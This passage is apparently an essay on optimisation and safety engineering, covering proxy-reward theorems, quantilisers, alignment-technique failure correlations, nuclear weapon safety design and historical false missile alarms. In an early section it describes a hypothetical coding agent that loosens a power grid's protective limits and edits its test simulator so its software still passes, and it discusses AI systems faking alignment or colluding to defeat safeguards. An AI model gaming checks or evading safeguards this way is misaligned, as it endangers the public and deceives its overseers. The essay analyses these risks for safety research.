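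The third theorem, called Goldilocks' Law, is more encouraging. It concerns an agent that still tries to raise the proxy reward but is penalised for moving away from the uninformed policies. The resulting probabilities have the same form as those of the Boltzmann optimiser, with *λ* as the optimisation pressure in place of *β*. However few bits the designer can send, some proxy and some positive *λ* give a true result better than *V*₀, as long as some of the best uninformed policies can turn out better than others. An agent of limited capability can therefore be both safe and useful.

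The proof shows that the true value begins to rise as *λ* increases from zero, but not how far it rises or when it starts to fall, so it cannot be used to choose the right amount of optimisation pressure. It also assumes that the proxy is a faint copy of the true reward with random noise added, so it does not guarantee that optimising a flawed proxy a little will always help. AI developers already limit optimisation in similar ways, by keeping a model close to an earlier version of itself during training and by stopping training early.

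### When random behaviour is dangerous

Marklund and colleagues illustrate their definition with a coding agent that maintains an electricity grid's software. Its proxy reward depends on having few outages and passing simulated safety tests. Most outages happen because protective equipment shuts down part of the grid when a sensor reading exceeds a limit. A very capable agent loosens these limits, which reduces outages, and then changes the simulator so that the software still passes. An agent acting at random might cause minor problems, but even writing a change that the company accepts would take considerable skill. Marklund and colleagues conclude that catastrophe comes from competence rather than incompetence.

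Random changes are harmless here because the company does not accept them, so their harmlessness depends as much on the company as on the agent. Random behaviour would be dangerous in a missile silo with a live launch button within reach. If a system pressed one of 1,000 buttons at random each day, and one of them launched the missile, the chance of a launch within a year would be 1 − 0.999^365, or about 31%.

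In the model's terms, the contemporary value *V*₀ is low in such a silo. The threshold must lie between *V̄* + *σ̄*/2 and *V*₀, so if *V*₀ is low enough, no valid threshold exists and the theorem does not apply. This is an inference from the assumptions of Marklund and colleagues, not their result. It bears on Wentworth's claim that great optimising power is sufficient but not necessary for extreme capabilities. The theorem supports a version of the sufficiency claim, since under its conditions a strong optimiser with a fixed and poorly specified objective is sufficient for catastrophe. It provides no evidence that catastrophe requires an optimiser, and the silo shows that catastrophe can happen without one.

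### Independent barriers and common causes

The silo becomes safer if engineers put barriers between the button and the missile. Three independent barriers that each fail one time in a thousand will all fail one time in a billion. Nuclear bomb designers rely on this kind of multiplication.

The calculation is wrong if a single cause can disable all three barriers. A fire might destroy them all, or a technician might wire them all wrongly from the same faulty diagram. If such an event happens one time in ten thousand, the total probability of failure is about one in ten thousand, or 100,000 times the first estimate. A fourth barrier would lower the probability that all the barriers fail independently to one in a trillion, but it would leave the total almost unchanged. Engineers would reduce the risk more by protecting the barriers from fire or having different people draw the diagrams.

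An optimiser can defeat several barriers at once even when their failures have no common cause. Suppose there are three barriers, and each lets through only one of 1,000 possible inputs. Random inputs from an accident will get past all three one time in a billion. A system that can test each barrier separately, and keep the inputs that work, needs at most 3,000 trials. If it has an accurate model of the barriers, it may not need any trials on the real ones. Multiplying the barriers' failure rates therefore gives the right odds for random accidents, but not for a system that chooses its inputs to get through.

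An optimiser can get past safeguards without any wish to cause harm, but only if doing so improves its score. The electricity grid had two safeguards, the protective limits and the simulated tests. They might never have failed together by chance, but both kept the agent from a higher score, so the agent found ways past both in the same search.

A system that does not optimise has a large advantage here. Nothing in it selects the situations in which all the barriers fail, so engineers can test the barriers separately, look for common causes of failure, and have some confidence in the result. They can lose this advantage if someone else searches for those situations. A saboteur can do this, and a company can do it unintentionally if it keeps generating designs until one passes all its safety checks. The design that passes may be safe, or it may have a flaw that all the checks miss.

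### Shared failures among alignment techniques

AI companies also rely on layers of protection. Dung and Mai (2025), in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, ask whether the techniques for aligning AI would fail under the same conditions. They start with a calculation like the one above. If ten techniques each fail one time in ten, independently of each other, all ten fail together one time in ten billion. If their failures are perfectly correlated, all ten fail together one time in ten, so using ten techniques is no safer than using one.

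They then compared seven techniques with seven conditions that might defeat them:

- the technique costs more than developers are willing to pay;
- AI capabilities become extreme or advance in sudden jumps;
- systems learn early in training to pretend to be aligned;
- several AI systems collude;
- training on a narrow task, such as writing insecure code, makes a model behave badly in many other areas;
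- judging an answer is not much easier than producing one;
- what a system learns in alignment training generalises dangerously to new situations.

In Dung and Mai's assessment, three techniques share almost all their weaknesses. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people rate a model's answers and training makes highly rated answers more likely. The second technique uses ratings from another AI that follows written principles. The third, weak-to-strong generalisation, trains a capable model on the judgements of a weaker supervisor. All three are cheap, but Dung and Mai judged them vulnerable to every other condition on the list, except that collusion does not affect reinforcement learning from human feedback. They attribute the overlap partly to the standard training process that all three build on.

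Other techniques differ more in how they can fail. In debate, two AIs argue opposite sides of a question before a human judge, which might expose a deceptive system but would fail if the debaters colluded. Representation engineering finds and alters the patterns in a network that correspond to concepts such as honesty. It has no debaters who could collude, but a system that became deceptive early might fool it. Dung and Mai judged that together the two would cover almost every condition except dangerous generalisation, provided developers can combine them. The techniques with the fewest weaknesses, including Scientist AI, a proposed predictor without goals, were also the most expensive to adopt.

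These are judgements rather than measurements, and some are uncertain even within the paper. For instance, Dung and Mai's table marks iterated amplification, in which people break hard tasks into easier ones for weaker AIs, as free from deception and collusion, but they write in the text that it may be prone to both. They call the analysis exploratory. Knowing that two techniques share a weakness also doesn't tell us how often they would fail together, because that depends on how likely the condition that defeats them is. But even a small chance would matter. If a condition that defeats all ten techniques in their calculation had a 1% probability, the total risk would be about 1% rather than one in ten billion.

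Removing goals would help with only part of this list. Deception and collusion are dangerous because the AI system may look for ways around its safeguards, and Dung and Mai say agency is arguably a precondition for deceptive alignment. A system with no goals could still fail because its trainers could not judge its answers or because it generalised badly from its training examples. Several techniques could miss such an error at once.

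### Quantilisers

If strong optimisation makes errors worse, designers might use less of it. Jessica Taylor, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), proposed a way to do this in a 2016 workshop paper. Her "quantiliser" starts with a distribution of ordinary actions, such as those people would take, weighted by how likely people are to take each one. It ranks these actions by expected usefulness and chooses at random from the best fraction *q*, so with *q* = 0.1 it chooses from the best 10%.

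The method limits expected harm even if nobody knows which actions are harmful. Let *γ*(*a*) be the ordinary probability of action *a*, and *c*(*a*) the harm it does, which is never negative. The best fraction has a total probability of *q*, so choosing only from it multiplies the probability of each action by at most 1/*q*. Writing *P*(*a*) for the quantiliser's probabilities:

Σ *P*(*a*)*c*(*a*) ≤ (1/*q*) × Σ *γ*(*a*)*c*(*a*)

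The expected harm is therefore at most 1/*q* times the ordinary level. MIRI's *New paper* (2015) explains that choosing from the best 10% causes at most ten times the expected harm of ordinary behaviour, and choosing from the best 1% at most 100 times. *Embedded Agency* compares this to picking apples from a heap with one rotten apple. If the heap holds 1,000 apples and a quantiliser picks at random from the best-looking 100, the chance of getting the rotten one is at most 1%. A maximiser will always take the rotten apple if it looks best.

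This avoids some of the translation problem, because the designer supplies examples of ordinary behaviour instead of listing everything that could go wrong. But the examples must be good, and the guarantee weakens with repetition. If a quantiliser with *q* = 0.1 makes six separate choices, a particular sequence of six actions can become up to a million (10^6) times as likely as usual. That matters if the actions are harmless individually but disastrous together. MIRI lists repeated decisions among the cases that ordinary quantilisers handle poorly, along with situations where ordinary actions tend to have very good or very bad results.

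Carey tested quantilisers in three computer games, each with a proxy that differed from what he wanted. In the first, a car had to climb out of a valley and reach a finishing line, but the proxy rewarded it for being further to the right. A program that maximised the proxy stayed on the hill on the right. In the second, a one-legged robot that was supposed to hop forwards got points for leaning forwards, and fell over. In the third, a pinball program trapped the ball between two bumpers, where it scored indefinitely. Quantilisers did better than the maximiser in all three games. The strictest quantiliser, with *q* = 0.01, also clearly beat simple imitation of human players in the hopping game, but quantilisers did somewhat worse than imitation in the other two, including pinball, the only game where the theory offered a guarantee.

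Google DeepMind considered limiting optimisation in *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) but did not expect it to be worthwhile, because it restricts all of an agent's planning and actions equally, whether or not they are dangerous. The paper also describes training that ignores results beyond a limited time, which discourages elaborate long-term schemes without reducing performance on short tasks.

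For a missile silo, the more serious limitation is that a quantiliser keeps any risk already present in ordinary actions. If a human crew launches a missile by mistake once in ten million shifts, a quantiliser that chooses from the best 1% of the crew's actions could do so as often as once in 100,000 shifts. A barrier between the controls and the missile would lower both rates.

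## Keeping a nuclear weapon from exploding by accident

Nuclear weapon designers depend on barriers like that one. A warhead can destroy a city in an instant and nobody can undo the damage, but nothing in the weapon searches for a way to cause that damage. A warhead is therefore the simplest test of Wentworth's claim that anything with extreme capabilities needs alignment.

### Always and never

Engineers sum up what they want from a nuclear weapon as "always/never". It must always work when someone with the authority orders its use, and it must never explode otherwise. These requirements conflict, because every switch that blocks an accidental explosion could also fail in an authorised attack. Weaver's *One in a Million, Given the Accident* gives an early example from Sandia National Laboratories, the American laboratory responsible for the overall safety of the weapons. In the late 1950s,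 Sandia's engineers wanted to fit missile warheads with a switch that would stay open until it sensed the conditions of flight. The Army objected that an extra switch would make the warheads less reliable.

Stevens (2001) explains in *The Origins and Evolution of S2C at Sandia National Laboratories* that the halves also conflict over timing. Safety engineers want the last switch to close as late as possible, ideally when nobody can call off the attack. Commanders want the weapon ready as soon as they have permission to use it. Stevens, who worked at Sandia for three decades, lost such an argument over the B61-5 bomb. The F-4 aircraft that carried it for NATO were too old to send the signal for its new safety switch in flight. He wanted the loading crew to send the signal on the ground, at the last practicable moment. The Air Force instead used a bypass on the bomb's case, so the bombs stood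 on alert in peacetime with one of their two main safety devices disabled.

### Three accidents

In the first stage of a modern warhead, a shell of ordinary high explosive surrounds a plutonium core, or "pit". Detonators set off the shell, the blast squeezes the pit from all sides, and a nuclear explosion begins. Early American bombs were easier to keep safe because crews stored the nuclear material separately and inserted it shortly before use. In the late 1950s designers began sealing the material inside at the factory, so that the weapons could be readied faster and carried on long-range missiles. From then on, safety depended on keeping stray electricity away from the detonators.

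On 24 January 1961, a B-52 bomber carrying two of these sealed bombs broke up over Goldsboro, North Carolina. One bomb fell free and broke apart on the ground. The other came down by parachute with little damage. According to the official summary, which Stevens reprints, there was no explosion and no detectable radiation, but a uranium-containing part of one bomb is still in the ground because crews dug down 50 feet without finding it.

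Parker Jones, a Sandia engineer, reached a more alarming conclusion in a secret 1969 memo, which the journalist Eric Schlosser later obtained for his history of nuclear accidents. As Weaver summarises the memo, the break-up and fall damaged or activated three of the bomb's four safety mechanisms. Only the fourth, a simple low-voltage switch set to "safe", kept the firing signal from the explosives. According to Schlosser, the story of the accident terrified the new defence secretary, Robert McNamara.

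A single event acted on three of the four safeguards, so together they gave less protection than four independent ones would have. Some of the devices of that time sensed acceleration or air pressure, and a bomb falling from a broken aircraft can produce the same readings as one dropped on purpose. The fourth safeguard, a switch, did work, but it was not very dependable either. A 28-volt current from the aircraft could turn such switches on, and Jones knew of flights on which a shorted wire or a human error had done so.

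The official summary of what happened is consistent with Jones's memo. Jones asked what would have happened with one more fault, which is a better question for judging the risk, though he could not say how likely that fault was. Stevens adds that Sandia had already designed a modification that would have helped the bombs withstand such an accident. The kits were in the supply pipeline, but the Air Force had not yet installed them.

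The next two accidents did spread radioactive material. On 17 January 1966 a B-52 with four bombs collided with its refuelling tanker over Palomares, Spain. The high explosive in two of the bombs went off when they hit the ground and scattered plutonium. American crews removed about 1,400 tons of soil and vegetation, and it took them until April to recover one of the other bombs from the sea. On 21 January 1968 another B-52 with four bombs crashed on the sea ice near Thule, Greenland.

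Accounts of Thule differ on how the bombs were destroyed. Wolfgang (2012), in *The Enhanced Nuclear Detonation Safety Theme*, quotes the Defense Department's summary that fire destroyed all four. Stevens writes that their high explosive detonated and contaminated the ice. The difference matters for safety because an explosion spreads plutonium much further than a fire does. The House Armed Services Committee's *Nuclear Weapons Safety* (1990), a report by the physicist Sidney Drell and two colleagues, estimates that the explosion of one warhead's high explosive could contaminate about 100 square kilometres, compared with about one for a fire.

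Neither crash caused a nuclear explosion. When the high explosive goes off at one place, it tends to blow the pit apart instead of squeezing it evenly, and this part of the design worked. But the military claimed more than it knew. Weaver quotes an assurance, reported in 1966, that the chance of an accidental nuclear explosion was so remote that it could be ruled out completely. In 1990 Drell's panel reported that new three-dimensional computer models had shown a greater risk for some warheads than previously estimated. The older two-dimensional models had been inadequate and in some cases misleading.

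The quickest improvement was to keep the bombs on the ground without changing them. For years the United States had kept armed bombers in the air around the clock in case of an attack, which exposed the bombs to plane crashes. It ended these flights the day after the Thule crash.

### The standards of 1968

Seven weeks after Thule, Carl Walske, who chaired the Pentagon committee that set requirements for nuclear weapons, sent new safety standards to the Atomic Energy Commission, the civilian agency that built them. Discussions had begun the year before. The House Armed Services Committee's report reproduces the text of his letter. The "Walske criteria" limit the probability that malfunctioning components cause a nuclear explosion before anyone has sent the signal that prepares the weapon for arming:

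- In normal storage and operation, the probability must not exceed one in a billion over the lifetime of each weapon.
- In abnormal conditions, such as a crash or a fire, it must not exceed one in a million for each weapon in each accident.

Readiness matters more once a missile is in flight. The version of the letter in Stevens's history allows a warhead a one-in-ten-thousand chance of exploding by accident between launch and the final arming signal.

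Walske had noticed that earlier requirements typically set a limit of one in a million without saying whether this meant per weapon, per year or for the whole stockpile. If it meant per weapon, a stockpile of 10,000 would have a total risk of about one in a hundred, which no politician could defend. A limit of one in a billion per weapon brings the total down to one in 100,000. Officials based the figure on what they thought the country would accept, and nobody had measured how safe a bomb could be. Weaver describes a 1950s Defense Department study in which other officials judged this very differently. They assumed that the public would tolerate nuclear accidents about as often as major natural disasters, which would have allowed a one in 125 chance each year of an accidental atomic bomb explosion.

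In April 1968 Walske added a standard for "one-point safety". If the high explosive detonates at any one point, the probability of a nuclear yield greater than four pounds of TNT must not exceed one in a million. The nuclear design has to achieve this without an added safety device. Designers could not assume a weapon would meet this standard. According to Citizendium's *One-point safe criterion*, an early test in 1957 produced a yield of 55 tons, more than 25,000 times the later limit.

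The words "any one point" ruled out an argument that Stevens recalls designers making. They had put the chance of a nuclear yield at about one in a thousand if the explosive went off at one particular point. They argued that an accident had perhaps a one in a thousand chance of setting it off there, and multiplied the two figures to get one in a million. The second figure was a guess about where a fire or a flying fragment would strike. The new wording requires the bomb to be safe even if the explosion starts at its worst point.

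### Strong links and weak links

Sandia's engineers first tried to meet the new standards by calculation. They wrote a program to find every combination of faults that could make an electrical system unsafe, and tried it on an imaginary kitchen stove. Even the stove had far too many possible failures for Sandia's fastest computer to work through. When the engineers heated and burned circuit boards, the plastic insulation charred and began to conduct electricity. This connected circuits that the wiring diagram showed as separate, so nobody could predict where the current would go inside a burning bomb.

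By mid-1969, Sandia's engineers had a new idea, which was to make a weapon's safety in an accident depend on a few parts with simple, well-understood physical properties. Stevens writes that they stopped asking how the system would behave in a fire and asked whether it would behave as they had predicted. Sandia named the resulting design Enhanced Nuclear Detonation Safety.

The design begins with an "exclusion region", a metal enclosure around the detonators and firing circuit. It keeps out electricity from every outside source, such as lightning, a damaged aircraft or a fallen power line. But the weapon also has to work, so the enclosure needs an opening for the real arming and firing signals.

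Two "strong links" guard that opening. These are tough switches that normally block the current, and both have to close before the weapon can arm. One closes only when it receives a "unique signal", a complex pattern that a short circuit or lightning strike is extremely unlikely to imitate. The weapon does not store this pattern, and the switch locks permanently if it receives a wrong one. The other closes when it senses motion that matches the weapon's intended flight, such as a particular acceleration or spin.

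A hot enough fire would eventually destroy both strong links, making it a common cause of failure. Designers therefore add a "weak link", such as a capacitor in the firing circuit, that the weapon cannot fire without and that fails permanently at a lower temperature. The fire should then disable the weapon before it defeats the strong links. Engineers call this the "thermal race". Wolfgang compares the strong link to a steel lock and the weak link to an ice cream bar, which melts long before the lock softens. The strong and weak links sit close together so that they experience the same conditions.

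The links cannot stop a crash from setting off the high explosive directly. That danger is the reason for one-point safety and for "insensitive" high explosives, which are much harder to detonate by accident. According to Drell's panel, an impact at about 100 miles per hour can detonate conventional high explosive, while the insensitive kind requires an impact at 1,200 to 1,300. The main benefit is that a crash is much less likely to scatter plutonium. But insensitive explosive has only about two thirds as much energy per pound, which makes a weapon heavier. In 1983 officials chose the conventional kind for the Trident II submarine missile. The safer kind would have meant smaller yields, perhaps 10% less range, or seven warheads on each missile instead of eight.

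Unlike these safeguards, which all protect against accidents, a "permissive action link" protects against misuse. It is a coded lock that stops people who have the weapon but not the code from arming it. The lock developed from a coded switch that a Sandia engineer had already invented. In 1960 members of Congress visited NATO bases in Europe and worried about who really controlled the American weapons there. Their scientific adviser, Harold Agnew of the Los Alamos laboratory, realised that the switch could help, and in June 1962 President Kennedy ordered such locks for the weapons that supported NATO.

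Sandia insisted on keeping the coded lock separate from the protection against accidents, although both use switches that block the arming circuit. Soldiers may have to unlock a weapon hours before they use it, if they use it at all. If the same switch also guarded against accidents, it would give no protection during that time. Not every weapon had a coded lock. In 1990 the order to launch a submarine's missiles came from outside the submarine, but the crew could physically launch them without an outside code. Drell's panel thought this arrangement should be reviewed.

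### How long known weaknesses lasted

Sandia developed the new safety system in 1972, and the first bomb equipped with it entered the stockpile in 1977. At the start of 1990, only 52% of American nuclear weapons had the system, and only 25% had insensitive explosives. More than two decades after Walske's letter, Drell's panel concluded that the government would have to modify or retire most of the stockpile to meet modern safety criteria.

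The main reason was that the military spent its money on new weapons first and left the old ones unmodified until it could replace them. A presidential task group had already complained about this in 1985. Officials had known since 1973 how to improve the stockpile's safety, but began to modify weapons only in 1984.

The short-range attack missile carried by American bombers caused the most concern. From 1974 onwards there were repeated warnings that a fire during an engine-start drill, or another aircraft crashing into a loaded bomber beside the runway, might scatter plutonium or even cause a nuclear explosion. The defence secretary took the missiles off the alert bombers in June 1990, after the danger had become public. But the Air Force kept them in reserve, and the panel pointed out that they would return to the bombers in a crisis, when stress would be greatest.

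Sandia acted much faster when it found a fault early. After the tests with charred circuit boards, it discovered the same weakness in a new weapon when the factory had made only about five. Sandia had the factory stop production, recalled the weapons already made and fitted fuses to prevent the problem. Correcting a fault in thousands of weapons already with the armed forces costs far more, and each year without an accident makes the expense look less urgent. Wolfgang reports that by 2012 all modern American weapons followed the new design principles.

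### Can anyone support a figure of one in a billion?

Nobody can test a bomb often enough to show that it meets the Walske criteria. Wolfgang points out that proving that even a single part meets a one-in-a-million standard would take more samples than the factories would ever make. Drell's panel called it "physically impossible to confirm quantitatively" that the weapons met either criterion in all circumstances.

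Real accidents provide little evidence of how safe a modern bomb is. Wolfgang counts 32 American accidents, none of which caused a nuclear explosion. Even if all 32 had been fair tests of a modern bomb, they would show with 95% confidence only that the chance of an explosion is below about 9% per accident. Many were not fair tests, because the bombs did not have their nuclear material inside.

The argument for the figures therefore depends on the failure rates of individual parts. Drell's panel accepted that analysis and tests support a failure rate of less than one in a thousand for a single strong link over a very broad range of accidents. If two links fail independently, the chance that both fail is less than one in a million, which meets the standard for accidents. Wolfgang adds a third switch with the same failure rate to meet the standard for normal conditions. He leaves this switch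 out of the calculation for accidents because he assumes the accident has already damaged it.

The assumption that the safeguards fail independently is the weakest step in this argument, but the bomb's designers have better grounds for it than programmers who write two versions of the same software. One strong link responds to a coded signal and the other to motion, so the same stray current should not close both. The melting point of a metal is also easier to know than the number of bugs in a program. Still, a fire might heat one side of the weapon faster than the other, or a factory might make the same mistake in both links. NTI's *A Perfect Record* also warns that official risk assessments may not account enough for human error, and that they have little data and no sure way to identify every possible failure.

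Weaver is more confident than the panel, and writes that a properly built system of this kind can assure both levels of safety whatever accident occurs. The panel's caution seems better justified, because the calculation covers only the failures that somebody has thought of. We can reasonably believe that a modern bomb is far safer than the one at Goldsboro, since engineers have blocked the known routes to an explosion. But one in a billion is a design target, and nobody knows how close the real figure is to it.

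As a remedy, the panel recommended a "red team" for each weapon, made up of people who had not designed it, to find dangers that the designers had missed.

### What the bomb does not have to know

In 1964 a bomber slid off an icy runway in Indiana and caught fire with its nuclear weapons on board. The weapons went through extreme cold and then intense heat, a combination their designers had not expected. Wolfgang argues that accidents like this persuaded engineers to stop designing against a list of expected accidents. A metal enclosure keeps electricity out whether it comes from a crash, a flood or something nobody has imagined. Its designers have to understand how a bomb explodes, but they don't need to foresee every way an accident could begin.

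This is a favourable case for Shah's approach. Engineers can use switches, a metal wall and a part that melts to meet the requirement that the weapon not detonate without the arming signals. These parts work without any information about cities or the people who live in them. Inside the bomb, Wentworth's translation problem remains only in the use of a coded signal and a pattern of motion that together stand for "someone meant to do this".

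The requirement can be this short because it leaves the decision to use the weapon to people. If a president orders an attack because of a false warning, the crew will send the correct signals, the strong links will close, and the bomb will explode as designed.

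## Nuclear warning systems and the minutes left to decide

The system that detects missiles and the people who interpret its output both affect whether a false warning leads a president to order a launch. The system follows fixed rules and pursues no outcome. But people may have only minutes to work out what its signals mean, and nobody can call back a launched missile.

### From detection to decision

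Blair (2019), in *The U.S. Nuclear Launch Decision Process*, gives a timetable for an attack by Russian land-based missiles. Blair, a former missile launch officer, counts in minutes from the Russian launch:

- 1: American satellites detect the heat of the missiles' engines.
- 4: Warning crews must report how confident they are that North America is under threat.
- 4 to 9: If their confidence is medium or high, officers notify the president and call whichever advisers they can reach.
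- 9 to 10: The head of Strategic Command, which controls the nuclear forces, briefs the president on the options.
- 10 to 15: Ground radars detect the missiles in mid-flight.
- 10 to 17: The president deliberates.
- 17 to 22: The president gives the order, the Pentagon transmits it and the launch crews authenticate it.
- 22 to 27: American land-based missiles leave their silos.
- 27 to 30: The first Russian warheads explode.

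Blair's timetable gives the president about seven minutes to decide. Lewis, in *Is Launch Under Attack Feasible?*, allows two or three at best. But in Blair's timetable the radars may not finish confirming the attack until minute 15, which would leave a president who waits for all the evidence two minutes to decide, close to Lewis's estimate.

A missile from a submarine near the coast could arrive in 15 minutes, according to the Arms Control Association's *Strengthening Checks on Presidential Nuclear Launch Authority*. If the first steps took as long as in Blair's timetable, they would take ten of those minutes. William Odom, a military aide in the White House, once received a false report of such a missile off the coast of Oregon. The National Security Archive's *Colonel Odom's "Chilling" Four A.M. Phone Call* quotes him wondering "how to use the remaining four or five minutes".

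Advisers can argue against a launch, but the Congressional Research Service (2024) notes that only the president has the authority to order one. Lewis adds that nobody can revoke the order if the alarm later proves false.

Most alarms never reach the president. Two senators investigated the American system after two false alerts in 1980 and published their findings in *Recent False Alerts from the Nation's Missile Attack Warning System* (Hart and Goldwater, 1980). The system's satellites must be sensitive enough to detect any launch, so they also pick up other sources of heat. In 1979, officers held 1,544 routine conferences about readings that did not suggest a threat, and 78 conferences about readings that might have indicated one. If a reading still looked dangerous, they called a "threat assessment conference" with more senior officers, which happened four times in 1979 and the first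 half of 1980. The last step, a conference that includes the president, had never taken place.

### Four false alarms

On 9 November 1979, screens at the North American Aerospace Defense Command (NORAD), which collects the warning data, showed a massive Soviet attack that included more than 200 missiles from submarines. The same picture appeared at the Pentagon and at the headquarters of Strategic Air Command, which then controlled the bombers and land-based missiles. According to Forden, in *False Alarms in the Nuclear Age*, launch crews received a preliminary warning and at least ten fighters took off. The president's emergency command aircraft also took off, without the president on board.

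The satellites and radars were working normally and had detected nothing. Some of them sent their data straight to the other command posts as well as to NORAD, so officers there noticed within a minute that the screens did not match the sensor data. Odom (1979), in *NORAD False Alarm*, passed on defence secretary Harold Brown's explanation that officers had ruled out an attack in less than six minutes. The Air Force Historical Foundation's *November 9, 1979* gives eight minutes. Brown also wrote that nobody had ordered any nuclear forces to a higher state of alert, so the missile crews may have received a warning but no order.

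The attack on the screens was a simulation for testing NORAD's computers that had entered the live display. Newspapers reported that someone had loaded the wrong tape, but the National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (2012) calls this a distortion. NORAD's commander, Hartinger (1980), reported that after months of tests investigators could not reproduce the exact failure and did not know whether a person, a computer or both had caused it. The military banned unannounced connections between the test computer and the live system, and built a separate test centre.

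A faulty chip caused the false alarm of June 1980. NORAD continuously sent messages to the other command posts to show that the lines were working. These messages had the same format as an attack warning, with zeros for the number of missiles. On 3 June the chip began randomly replacing some of the zeros with twos. At 2:26 a.m. the screen at Strategic Air Command showed two missiles coming from submarines, and 18 seconds later it showed more. Bomber crews started their engines.

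Again the sensors had detected nothing. The numbers changed without any pattern and differed between command posts. Hart and Goldwater write that all the command posts recognised the error within minutes, although the Department of Defense's *False Missile Alert* (1980) puts the length of the whole incident at about half an hour. Engineers then installed a program to catch the error if it happened again. The error recurred on 6 June while NORAD was trying to reproduce it, and the program failed to identify it immediately. Bomber crews started their engines a second time. NORAD later changed the line check so that it no longer resembled an attack warning. It also installed a display of its outgoing messages, which its staff had been unable to see before.

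Shortly after midnight on 26 September 1983, the Soviet Union's warning satellites falsely reported five American missiles. The satellites viewed the edge of the Earth at a shallow angle so that a rising missile would stand out against the dark of space. That night, the sun, a satellite and the American missile fields lined up so that high clouds reflected sunlight into the sensor.

The officer in charge, Stanislav Petrov, judged the warning false and did not report it as an attack. He had learned to expect a massive American strike, and he reasoned that nobody would start a war with only five missiles. He had little independent evidence. No other source confirmed the launches, but ground radars cannot detect a distant missile until it rises above the horizon, so the lack of radar confirmation proved little at first. Forden thinks the Soviet Union might have launched its own missiles if the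 sunlight had looked like hundreds of launches. The Soviets apparently responded to the false alarm by placing more satellites in a different orbit, to view the missile fields from a second angle.

On 25 January 1995, Russian radars detected a rocket that Norwegian and American scientists had launched to study the northern lights. It climbed to about 930 miles. To the radar crews, it looked like a missile from an American submarine that might explode high in the atmosphere and blind their radars before a larger attack. President Boris Yeltsin said the next day that he had activated his "nuclear football" for the first time. The device connected him to his military advisers.

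Russian satellites were monitoring the American missile fields, so Forden infers that Yeltsin's screen showed no large attack. He estimates that the alarm lasted less than ten minutes. The United States later proposed a joint centre in Moscow for sharing warning data, but Forden reports that even American officials doubted it would have helped. In 1995 the centre could only have assisted with the launch notification, which had already gone out. Russia also would not trust the United States to report an American attack.

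### Would better organisation prevent the next one?

Charles Perrow, a sociologist, argued in *Normal Accidents* (1984) that some systems will have serious accidents however well people run them. Such systems are complex, meaning their parts interact in ways nobody planned and operators cannot easily see. They are also tightly coupled, meaning one step follows another too quickly for anyone to stop a failure from spreading. Adding a safety device can make matters worse, because it adds another part that can interact with the rest. The alarms of 1979 and 1980 fit this description well, since a test of the computers caused the first and a check on the communication lines caused the second.

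Todd La Porte, Karlene Roberts and other researchers at Berkeley reached a more hopeful conclusion by studying organisations that do dangerous work with very few disasters, such as aircraft carriers and air traffic control. This "high-reliability" school attributes their record to backup equipment and staff, constant training, a habit of learning from mistakes, and leaders who put safety first.

The political scientist Scott Sagan compared the two theories in *The Limits of Safety* (1993), using the history of American nuclear forces. No accidental war had happened, which seemed to favour the high-reliability school, but he found so many near-accidents that he mostly sided with Perrow. According to the National Security Archive, he argued that the false alarms could have ended much worse if they had coincided with a Soviet missile test or a political crisis. This is quite plausible, since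 on 15 March 1980, less than three months before the chip failed, the Soviet Union launched four submarine missiles for training, and the path of one looked so unusual that American officers called a threat assessment conference.

Sagan also accused officials of blaming a cheap chip or a careless individual for faults in the system's design. Whether they learned enough is debatable. They corrected each known cause, and the congressional audit office (GAO, 1985) identified lax test procedures as well as the chip. But fixing one cause does little to prevent an alarm from a different one, and the second American alarm came only seven months after the first.

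By contrast, *Presidential Decision Time Regarding Nuclear Weapons Employment* (Chambers, Warden et al., 2019), a study Congress required, points out that people recognised every past false warning as false before it led to a presidential decision. It considers the probability of a massive American launch without a real threat extremely low.

They may be right, but the record cannot prove it. Hart and Goldwater count 147 possibly threatening detections between January 1979 and June 1980, none of which led to a launch. By the rule of three, this shows with 95% confidence only that the chance of a mistaken launch is below about 2% per detection. At nearly 100 detections a year, a 2% chance would mean about two mistaken launches a year. The real risk is surely far lower, but the reason to think so is the system's design, which kept the sensors separate from the faulty computers and let officers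 look at both.

### What a human check requires

Harold Brown warned President Carter in 1980 that another false alarm was possible, and said that "human safeguards" would prevent any irreversible action. A person can act as that safeguard only if they have enough time, have evidence that does not come from the same faulty source, and are willing to reject the machine's warning.

The National Security Archive retells a story about Zbigniew Brzezinski, Carter's national security adviser, from a memoir by his former colleague Robert Gates. In Gates's account, Odom woke Brzezinski at 3 a.m. to report 250 Soviet missiles, then called again to say there were 2,200. Brzezinski was convinced that the United States had to hit back. He was one minute from telephoning the president when Odom called a third time to say that other warning systems had detected no launches. This new evidence changed Brzezinski's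 mind. The Archive places the incident in November 1979, while Kimball (2019) dates it to 3 June 1980.

Automation bias is the tendency to trust a machine over other evidence. Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick measured it in *Does automation bias decision-making?* (1999), in which students monitored gauges during a simulated flight, some with a computer aid that was usually right. When the aid failed to point out an event, the students using it responded correctly about 59% of the time, compared with about 97% for students who had no aid. Many of the students with the aid also followed its wrong advice even though accurate gauges contradicted it.

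The students had nothing at stake, and an officer who knows the consequences of a mistaken launch may be more sceptical. But the experiment suggests that pairing a person with a machine does not give two independent checks, because the person may stop looking at the other instruments.

How much scepticism is reasonable also depends on the political situation. Suppose that serious false alarms occur twice a year, and that the chance of a real attack in a calm year is one in 1,000. Only about one serious alarm in 2,000 would then be real. Now suppose that the chance of an attack rises to one in 100 in a single week of a crisis. False alarms still occur at a rate of about 0.04 a week, so about one alarm in five would be real. A president would have much more reason to believe an alarm during the crisis, even though the equipment's reliability had not changed, which is why Sagan's worry about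 a false alarm at such a time is so serious.

Scepticism is also risky, because a crew that dismisses false alarms more readily may also dismiss a real one. The warning system therefore has the same "always/never" conflict as the bomb. Hart and Goldwater noticed an "air of confusion" among the crews after they had recognised the error in June 1980, and asked whether the crews could have dealt with a real attack that followed some stray data.

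### Buying time and giving it up

A president has to hurry mainly because an enemy knows where the land-based missile silos are and could destroy the missiles before they launch. "Launch on warning" means firing them after sensors detect an attack but before the first warhead lands. Without that option, a president could wait to see whether any warheads arrive, but could lose the missiles in the silos.

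American officials have argued about launching on warning since the 1950s. According to an early analysis reproduced by the National Security Archive (2019), missiles, unlike bombers, cannot turn back after a false warning. McNamara, Kennedy's defence secretary, reportedly said that the United States would never launch on warning, even if it had to build 10,000 missiles to make sure that enough survived. In the autumn of 1979, Odom recommended dropping the option from the war plan because the sensors were "just not good enough", but his superiors kept it. Under President Reagan, official policy was to leave Soviet planners uncertain whether the United States would launch on warning, without relying on it irrevocably.

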